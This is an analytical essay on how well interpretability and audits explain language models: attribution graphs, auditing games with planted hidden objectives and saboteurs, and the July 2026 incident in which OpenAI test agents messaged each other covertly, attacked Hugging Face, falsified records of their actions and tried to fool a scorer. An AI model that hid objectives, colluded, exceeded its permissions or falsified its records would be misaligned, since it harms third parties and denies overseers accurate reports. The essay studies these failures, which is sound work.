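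The copy is far from perfect. In tests on a smaller model, with the easiest prompts left out, the best copy chose the same next token as the original only half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers reuse the original's attention unchanged and add a correction wherever the copy differs from the original, so that the output matches exactly. But nobody can interpret the corrections, and the copy may still reach the output by different steps.

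Next, a program draws an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has the strength

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the first feature's activation and *w* is the weight between the two. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the program prunes the graph. It turns the arrows into each node into shares that add up to 1, and then adds up every route from a node to the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 0.5 of its input from features that promote the word "Austin", 0.3 directly from features for Texas, and 0.2 directly from features that promote capitals. If the "say Austin" features in turn get 0.6 of their input from Texas, the total influence of Texas is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

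By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, usually around a tenth of all nodes. Removing the rest makes the graph less complete. For one acronym the researchers traced, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, where 1 is best, while the default graph of 55 nodes scored 0.70.

A person then has to interpret what remains. She labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it promotes, and she groups features that play the same role in this prompt. One of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas. That detail doesn't matter when the question is about Dallas, so she can group it with the other Texas features, but she might have to keep it separate for another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none good enough.

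In the finished diagram for Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The diagram also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model takes a shortcut alongside the two steps.

This account describes the copy, so the researchers tested it on the original model, having already settled how to label and group the features. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model answered with something other than a capital. They also traced the same question about Oakland. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features from that trace, the model answered "Sacramento".

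The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would give no reason to expect Sacramento. The tests are coarse, though, since they change whole groups of features, and the researchers typically reported the layer where a change had the most effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predict the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

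### What one account costs

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. Understanding one graph took a few hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, say that fully annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours.

If a quarter of the attempts succeed, developer B can expect only about ten satisfying accounts from the forty prompts that two people could try to trace in two weeks, at three hours each. Each account would take twelve hours of work, assuming that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Refusals may be easier or harder to trace than the prompts Anthropic tried, and B won't know until it starts.

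Researchers also have to train the copy before they can trace any prompt, which takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 210 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. A developer can then use the same copy for every prompt it traces in that model.

In *Understanding and the Black Box Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Crook (2025) judges that mechanistic interpretability can deliver detailed explanations but takes significant time and labour. Crook also argues that understanding consists of abilities. Together these views fit the case of B fairly well, since the specialists could acquire the ability to explain their model's refusals, but it would take them hours of work.

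Some attempts would fail even with more hours of work. Because the method copies the model's attention unchanged, it cannot explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku correctly picks (B), 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were corrections, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The same problem might arise with B if its users misspell drug names.

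People can also mislabel the features they find. The team checked its labels for addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found numerous mistakes. For example, it had labelled a feature as detecting any total ending in 5, when the feature was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such an exhaustive check is impossible for most topics, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much harder for refusal features, which have many gradations.

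### Any answer, but not every answer

Suppose B's model gives a million answers a day, and B employs ten people who can each spend six hours a day on tracing. Assume, generously, that every attempt succeeds within three hours and that every answer is one token long, as "Austin" is. The team then produces 20 accounts a day. If the hospital picks any one answer, the team can explain it the same day, but explaining all the answers from a single day would take the team 50,000 working days, or about two hundred years.

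"We can explain any answer our model gives" is therefore true if it means that B can explain whichever one the hospital chooses, and false if it means that B can explain them all. Let *E*(*x*) mean that B explains answer *x*, let ∀*x* mean "for every answer", and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". Then

∀*x* ◇*E*(*x*) does not imply ◇∀*x* *E*(*x*)

Likewise, a person with one free evening can accept any one of five invitations for that evening, but not all five. So B could have available understanding of each answer without having available understanding of everything its model did that day.

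This matters when B wants to know whether the model is doing something wrong that nobody has noticed, because B then has to choose which answers to trace. But if a nurse complains about a particular refusal, she has already chosen the answer that needs explaining, and three hours may be a reasonable time to spend on it.

B could trace a random sample. Suppose one answer in a thousand comes from a faulty computation that looks normal from outside. The 20 answers the team traces in a day would have about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>) of including such an answer. To have a 95% chance of finding one, B would have to trace about 3,000 answers, which would take the team 150 working days, and B might have replaced the model by then.

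A better hope is that one account covers many answers. The clock account of the small network for modular addition covers all 12,769 sums, so nobody has to trace them separately. If a thousand accounts were enough for the million answers, the team could produce them in 50 working days. The argument about how long tracing takes therefore depends on how far the account of a single answer generalises.

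There is some evidence that it does. The graph for Oakland has the same structure as the one for Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku has features for harmful requests in general, which receive input from features for many particular kinds of harm. If B's model has similar features, its refusals may have a common explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. They found that Haiku often chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, but they saw signs of this in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead, or their features sometimes fail to show it. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A person who had traced one of those prompts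 would not know which features to look for in the next. She might recognise the pattern after tracing several, but that is more work. A larger copy with more features also tended to make each feature more specific.

The calculation also underestimated the time needed for longer answers. An attribution graph explains one token, so tracing every token of a 200-token answer separately would take 200 graphs and 600 hours. Much of that time would go to tokens of no interest, but choosing the interesting ones also takes judgment.

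### Graphs for a few cents

Two months after the papers on Haiku, Anthropic (2025) released software for drawing attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. People still had to do the labelling and grouping. In 2026 other researchers used language models to do this work.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) record which words of a prompt activate each unit and which outputs the unit promotes, and a program then groups units with similar records. One language model writes descriptions of each group. A second model sees only a description and predicts how strongly each word affects the group, or how the group affects each output. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values, so it measures how well the second model can derive the group's behaviour from the description. On questions about state capitals, the model-written descriptions averaged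 0.77 for inputs, against 0.78 for descriptions written by people. For outputs, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65. The comparison probably favours the model, because the program generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

Patel and colleagues used an even simpler procedure. They gave a language model short descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to sort them into groups, which cost about 5 US cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. They tested the procedure on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about American states and half about countries. It found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the procedure missed them. The researchers also checked the groups by intervening on them.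 Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

At these prices B could have a million graphs annotated for between $50,000 and $600,000 a day, instead of employing half a million people. That would be expensive but no longer absurd, though the price leaves out training the copy and drawing the graphs. The estimate also assumes that the method works as well on B's model as on the one Patel and colleagues studied, which has about 2 billion weights. They got good results on the capitals circuit, which researchers already knew well. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier studies had found. The program also ignores the arrows between features, the part of the graph that shows how one step leads to another.

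Reliability has improved much less than cost. Patel and colleagues compared machine-made groups with human-made ones by testing whether a group's label helped a language model recognise texts that activate the group. Both scored about 82%. But a label can fit its group perfectly even when the graph misrepresents the original network, and better labels don't help explain attention or the corrections that nobody can read. Patel and colleagues treat tracing as a source of hypotheses that must then be tested.

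Someone also has to read the results. In a further trial, Patel and colleagues had their program annotate 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. Another language model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers looked at the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, the model was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active, although the sentence didn't mention water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers now have an idea of why the model wrote "Fork", but nobody has a similar idea for the 990 graphs no one opened, even though their labels are in a file.

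If B's staff spent one minute reading each of a million annotated graphs a day, they would need almost 17,000 hours daily. If they didn't read them, B would be like company C, whose staff have not learned from the explanations its program prints. B would have available understanding of each answer with much less effort, but would still hold an account of very few.

Help from a language model might speed up some of the reading. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should teach people about itself in conversation, adapting to what each person already knows. They admit that this may sacrifice completeness and is less suitable for high-stakes uses, since a deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching. B could limit that risk by having the model teach from tested graphs, but each staff member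 would still need time to learn.

### The search for the smallest circuit

Some accounts might be infeasible to produce even with unlimited staff. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit within a size limit is NP-hard. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) count that work among the significant critiques of the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.

Circuit tracing avoids this difficulty by solving an easier problem. The pruning program calculates one influence score for each node and keeps the highest-scoring nodes, without trying every possible set. Drawing the graph is also manageable, since the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of active features. However, nobody knows whether a smaller set of features would explain the answer equally well.

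For many purposes that is acceptable. Finding the shortest route through many addresses is also NP-hard, but delivery firms use routes that are good enough. Williams and colleagues give a further reason not to insist on one ideal circuit. They argue that a network need not have a single correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, predict and intervene. The hospital needs to know which nurses the model will refuse, but it does not need a proof that B's explanation is the shortest possible.

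Another reply is that the proofs concern only worst cases, and that a trained network may be much easier to analyse because training fits it to data full of regularities. The 97 capital questions out of 100 are only weak evidence for this, because researchers picked that task knowing that it had a simple circuit. The failures don't support the opposite view, because neither happened for lack of time to search. Tracing failed on the question about 1945 because the method leaves out attention, and on the scrambled request because the copy was poor.

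The search becomes a problem when features matter because they are inactive. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, but a normal attribution graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones come on. With 235 active features on each of ten tokens, that takes 2,350 experiments. If an inactive feature comes on only when two active ones are switched off together, there are about 2.8 million pairs to try, and if three must be off, there are more than two billion combinations.

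To find the "can't answer" features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown Michael Batkin instead of searching through combinations. They concentrated on features that were active for at least one of the two. B's specialists could do the same with two questions about a sedative that differ only in whether a nurse or a veterinary surgeon is asking, but they would first have to suspect that the profession makes a difference.

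## Audits of a model with a planted objective

An *auditing game* tests how well investigators can find a model's hidden tendency without being told what to suspect. Experimenters train the model to have that tendency, so they can tell whether the investigators have found it. The games therefore measure available understanding fairly directly. B's two weeks were only an estimate, but a game shows whether particular people, given particular access, tools and a deadline, derive the account.

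### Four teams with three days

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted the objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly. A reward model is a second network that scores an assistant's answers during training, in place of human judges. An assistant may learn to exploit flaws in these scores instead of helping its users.

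The researchers trained their model on invented documents that described 52 flaws of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal its objective when questioned. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents. So the researchers had planted an objective more general than a set of habits, and anyone who worked it out could predict behaviour that nobody had trained into the model.

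Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an outside customer would, and did not find it.

The winners asked the model questions meant to trip it up, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features. In a follow-up study, the researchers, who now knew the planted objective, examined eight techniques. One of them makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The model had been trained to keep the objective secret only in the assistant's messages, so it could reveal the objective when writing as the user.

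Three skilled teams with full access could therefore get the account within three days. It is less clear that conversation alone was not enough, since only one team had to rely on it. The winners' success also doesn't show whether they needed the weights, the data or both. Training data is an unusual resource in an audit like this, because a team that finds the documents about reward models has read what the model was taught and only has to confirm that the model learned it. Developer B could search its own data this way, but the hospital could not.

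None of the teams had to trace a circuit. They were looking for an account that names the model's objective. Such an account helps someone predict what the model will do with a recipe, but not which features will cause it to add chocolate.

### Replacing the teams with agents

Expert auditors are scarce, and each person can play such a game only once because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives these reasons for handing the same game to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and uses tools over many steps without a person's help. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs and often stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

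If runs succeeded or failed independently, at least one of four would give a right answer about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87<sup>4</sup>). Pooling many runs did no better, so either the agents tend to make the same mistakes or the pooling step loses right answers. Anthropic also warns that it developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, which may have inflated the result.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the audits from a single model to 56. They trained each model to have one of 14 tendencies, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or a habit of rigging programs to pass particular tests. They planted each tendency in two ways, by training on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed it, or on 40,000 documents that described it. They also used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train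 the models not to confess. An agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its tendency. The agent succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted tendency.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from many prompts that a helper model wrote | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
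| Answers with a forced opening, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Conversations that an automated tester had already held | 30.9% |
| Answers altered by pushing the activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need the model's activations. Tools that used them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. In the first game, however, the teams with full access won. Unlike those teams, these agents had no training data to search, which may explain much of the difference.

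Extra tools could make an auditing agent perform worse. The honesty tool often produced false confessions of misconduct, which the agents then pursued. In other cases the agents had good evidence but failed to use it. For a model that rigged its programs, a sparse autoencoder displayed features for the format of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for rigging. Whether an account is available therefore depends on how well the investigator can turn evidence into a hypothesis, as well as on access, tools and time. B's estimate assumes that its three specialists have this skill.

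Even when an audit succeeds, someone who receives the ten guesses still has to find out which one is right before she can use it to predict anything.

### The same tendency, easier or harder to find

The success rate also depended on how the researchers planted the tendency. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind.

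Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this effect with 61 small models and three harmless tendencies, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the tendency about equally often. They then used a language model trained to describe another network's activations in words, and checked how often its descriptions led to the right answer. Although the models behaved much alike, an account was far easier to get for some than for others. The descriptions led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average for models trained directly, and 16.3% for models that had learned the same tendency by imitating another model's answers. The average was 10.8% for models trained with the tendency worked into one stage of the developer's original training data, which is closer to how a tendency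 might arise by accident.

Training a model on one narrow subject leaves strong traces in its activations, even when it reads unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such traces in 33 models and describes them as artificially strong compared with those from realistic training. An investigator who can compare the model with an earlier version may therefore find a planted objective quickly but learn little about her chances of finding one that arose naturally.

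Planting an objective doesn't always make an audit easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical models, including one towards lower doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 of these models, starting from ten biased answers. It did best on the bias about race and worst on one about age. When it had only the models' text, it did better with models that mentioned the bias in their chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), with a correlation of 0.79.

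Planting had also damaged some models' general abilities. Among the models with the race bias, those that kept more medical competence revealed more about the bias, but among the models with a gender bias, those that kept more ability to chat revealed less. These are only correlations, but they suggest that planting that damages a model's abilities can hide a tendency as well as expose it.

### What the experimenters say in reply

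The experimenters mostly concede that planted tendencies may not represent natural ones. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own games, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally. They defend planting because it supplies a known answer, without which nobody could count what an audit missed. Sheshadri and colleagues add that auditors should test their tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind of training best imitates the difficulty of future models. That seems right, although it yields a range of success rates and doesn't show which rate applies to B's model.

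One of Anthropic's agents also found unexpected behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a state the company calls "spiritual bliss". This shows that audits can find natural tendencies, but it doesn't show what share of those tendencies audits find.

A further objection is that the players know there is something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, partly addressed this by including models that had not been trained to sabotage. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two without that training. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours and the help of an automated agent to work out which of the five were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which coin tosses would do once in 32 attempts on average.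 He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two, though he saw some warning signs in those as well.

Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and they regard this as the main limitation of the game. They add that a model might behave well whenever it recognises an audit, and that sabotage that looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to detect.

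### When an audit finds nothing

The auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so she has to decide what to make of a failure. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden tendency of the relevant kind, and let *s* be the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that the tendency is there after a search that found nothing is

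*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 10%. If *s* is 58%, as for the best tool in *AuditBench*, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If *s* is 22.2%, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%. For a natural tendency, *s* could be lower still. Running the same agent again helps if its failures are partly random, but not if none of its runs would include the right question.

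A search that finds nothing is also poor evidence that the model cannot be explained. One model, trained on one set of documents and with the weaker secrecy training, was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this tendency in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words. Similarly, B's specialists might fail with last year's software but succeed with this year's.

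### Deriving an explanation or remembering one

An agent can give the right answer without getting it from the network it is investigating. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains what each part of a known circuit does. They compared its explanations with those human researchers had published for six tasks. In one task, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent designed its own experiments and used its tools about 14 times for each part. It matched the published explanations fairly well, but so did a language model that only received one fixed batch of results.

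The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.1, the language model inside the agent, about the circuit for the Mary sentences. It listed the parts by number and gave their roles without running any experiment. It had evidently memorised the published result in training. The agent's earlier analysis had given no sign of this, since it never mentioned recognising the task and mostly used different terms from the original paper.

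To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers replaced its experimental results with a mixture:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The agent's accuracy hardly changed until α exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply. An agent that worked purely from memory would do equally well at every α, so this one did not rely on memory alone. At lower values, it may have made out the pattern despite the noise or relied on what it remembered.

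Deriving an account shows that it can be obtained from the network with the stated tools, but recalling one does not. B could not rely on recall, because nobody has published an explanation of its model's refusals. When a company claims that its agent has derived an explanation, one should ask whether that explanation was already published or easy to guess, and whether the agent's answer changes when the evidence does. Recall is now a possible problem in the game about reward models too, since newer language models may have read about the chocolate.

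The published explanations were not a reliable answer key either. Researchers had described one part as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published description would have scored lower, even though its answer might have been more accurate. Planting a tendency reduces this problem, because the experimenters know what they planted, but doesn't eliminate it. The models in *AuditBench* also have quirks from their earlier training, and an agent that correctly reports one of these gets no credit.

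Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check an agent's grouping of a model's parts without a known correct answer. If two parts do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. Scores run from −1 to 1. For the Mary sentences in the model GPT-2, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The check applies only to the grouping, and an agent could group the parts correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

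### An account that no one has read

In the sabotage game, the automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of its tests, with scores and summaries. On its own, it exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts for the other two contained obvious sabotage and even statements of intent, which the agent almost always noted in its summaries of individual transcripts. But it left this evidence out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into an overall report. Bowman found the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

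Until he did so, Anthropic did not hold an account of those two models, because nobody there could have explained why they were unsafe to use. It is less clear whether the agent held one. On Delarivière and Van Kerkhove's view, an agent might understand a model if it could answer questions about the sabotage and predict new instances. This agent's overall report missed the sabotage, so the agent probably would not have qualified.

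A better agent might describe the sabotage correctly on the first page of its report. Anyone at the company could then come to hold that account by reading for ten minutes, so the understanding would be about as easily available as it could be. But if nobody opens the report over the weekend and the company releases the model on Saturday, the report makes no difference to the decision.

If the agent took part in the release meeting and objected, as A's engineer did on behalf of the veterinary surgeons, the people there could question it about other cases and change their plans. The group, including the agent, would then be using the account, provided its human members had good reason to trust what the agent told them. They could check this with the same written prediction test they used for the engineer.

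## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, explained after the event

In the sabotage game, Anthropic had the evidence in its files before anyone there could explain what was wrong with two of the models. OpenAI was in a similar position during a real incident in July 2026. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of what the agents had done and written, but it did not yet know that they were responsible for the break-in.

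The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but many found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

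OpenAI gives most of the following dates in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and see that agents are exchanging messages, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
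| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilds before it resumes testing | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, but their leaders do not see the significance of the messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out without knowing whose they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
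| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and says so publicly on 21 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | |

### Records without an account

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The transcripts that would have explained the intrusion were on OpenAI's own computers. Hugging Face had meanwhile reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know which model was behind them. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The companies did not connect the intrusion to OpenAI's transcripts until 20 July, when they compared what they had found.

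OpenAI had the records and people able to study them, but nobody there knew there was an attack to explain. Developer B's specialists, by contrast, know which refusals they would investigate and only need someone to tell them to start. One could still say that OpenAI had available understanding all along, but that relies on an estimate of how long an investigation would take, which leaves out the time before anyone thinks of investigating.

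Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on earlier warnings. One team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, and other staff dealt with the failed service in July. Collective understanding in Zhu, Lu and Ding's sense requires people to combine what they know, and OpenAI's staff had not done this when testing resumed on 7 July.

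### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they needed more data. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote in their chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

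Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript were only that long, three people reading ten hours a day would need about six years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but is not confident that it would have noticed any.

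The records were also incomplete and partly false. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified some entries about their own actions. Every falsification METR found was a small, obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

### Why the agents attacked

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded instead, in August, that many agents already had the answer to their task but had worked it out by a forbidden route. These agents wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way, so they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the scorer worked and then trick it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have got full marks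 by handing in the answer they had.

METR's analysis agents sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined the attack. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main reason for about 30. METR had no time to check this sorting carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

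The two explanations lead to different predictions about what the agents would do once they had the answers. If they had only wanted answers, they should have stopped. On METR's account they would carry on, and many did, for days. METR's account also suggests that the agents might have stopped if they had been told that nobody would check how they got the answers, but this hasn't been tested.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with its technical report, still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' worries about the scorer. OpenAI puts more weight on impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved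 one.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

### What the agents wrote and what the network computed

METR and OpenAI based these accounts on what the agents wrote and did. Claude's false description of how it adds 36 and 59 is a reason to be cautious about what models write about their own reasoning, but a chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. The agents wrote down their plans before acting, so an investigator can check whether their actions matched the plans.

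The text still leaves some questions open. Agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript would also have seen. METR does not know why. The agents may have known that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, learned in training to ignore readers of their reasoning, or relied on the published description of the test. METR also found very little written reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, perhaps because the agents weren't trying to avoid it or because they didn't write that reasoning down.

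It is also unclear why agents risked their own tasks to help others. OpenAI thinks the habit of improvising ways to communicate spread from training in which agents were allowed to work together. When it reviewed old chains of thought, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since other habits were also changing then. A better test would be to train a similar model without the teamwork and see whether it behaves the same way.

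An account from the network's internals could answer other questions. Researchers could look for features that represent approval from other agents, suppress them at the point where an agent decides to join, and see whether it still joins. This would be like the experiment that replaced Texas with California, though nobody knows whether features for approval exist. The transcripts are too long for researchers to trace every token, but the chain of thought could help them choose a few decisive tokens.

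OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible way to treat a model that has just attacked another company, but although the weights still exist, nobody can derive an account from them until OpenAI restores access.

### Correction and responsibility

An account derived afterwards is arguably early enough for correcting a model and deciding who is responsible. Some corrections need no account of the agents' reasons. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 and 20 July and had shut down the research model by 25 July, before METR arrived. It also found in early experiments that a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. Someone can use that result without knowing why it holds.

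Retraining depends much more on the explanation. OpenAI plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These measures are reasonable if impossible tasks and pressure from other agents led to the attack, but they might miss the problem if training produced a broader willingness to cheat. METR has called for investigations of how training produces such motives, as The Decoder reports, but METR's agreement with OpenAI left out that question, which OpenAI studied alone. If somebody does the work, there is still time to find the right explanation before training the next model, so the first half of the argument holds.

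Responsibility depends less on the agents' reasons than on what OpenAI's staff knew in May, June and early July. OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post published the same day that they "should have". It admits a failing only in the post, since "could have" applies to any signal that someone might have followed up.

METR's investigation could not settle this because it did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI also supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, apart from the cuts it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. To decide who was responsible, people need an account that someone other than the company under investigation can obtain and check. An account that only OpenAI can derive is therefore not enough for Hugging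 Face.

### Whether a late account can prevent anything

An account derived afterwards came too late to protect Hugging Face from this attack. OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended, and METR published its findings more than five weeks after that. Such accounts can still help with prevention, though, because the agents had behaved in similar ways before. After the incidents of late May, OpenAI had about six weeks to work out that its agents were cooperating and getting onto the internet, and to tell the people who ran its tests. METR's team later needed six days on site to examine a much larger body of evidence.

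Stopping an agent also takes less understanding than explaining its behaviour. Someone who sees an agent attacking a system outside its task can end the run without knowing about the imaginary scorer. OpenAI already had programs that monitored chains of thought for misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so their success on that incident is weaker evidence of how they would do on a different one. An alert also has to lead to action, and the alert on 27 June did not.

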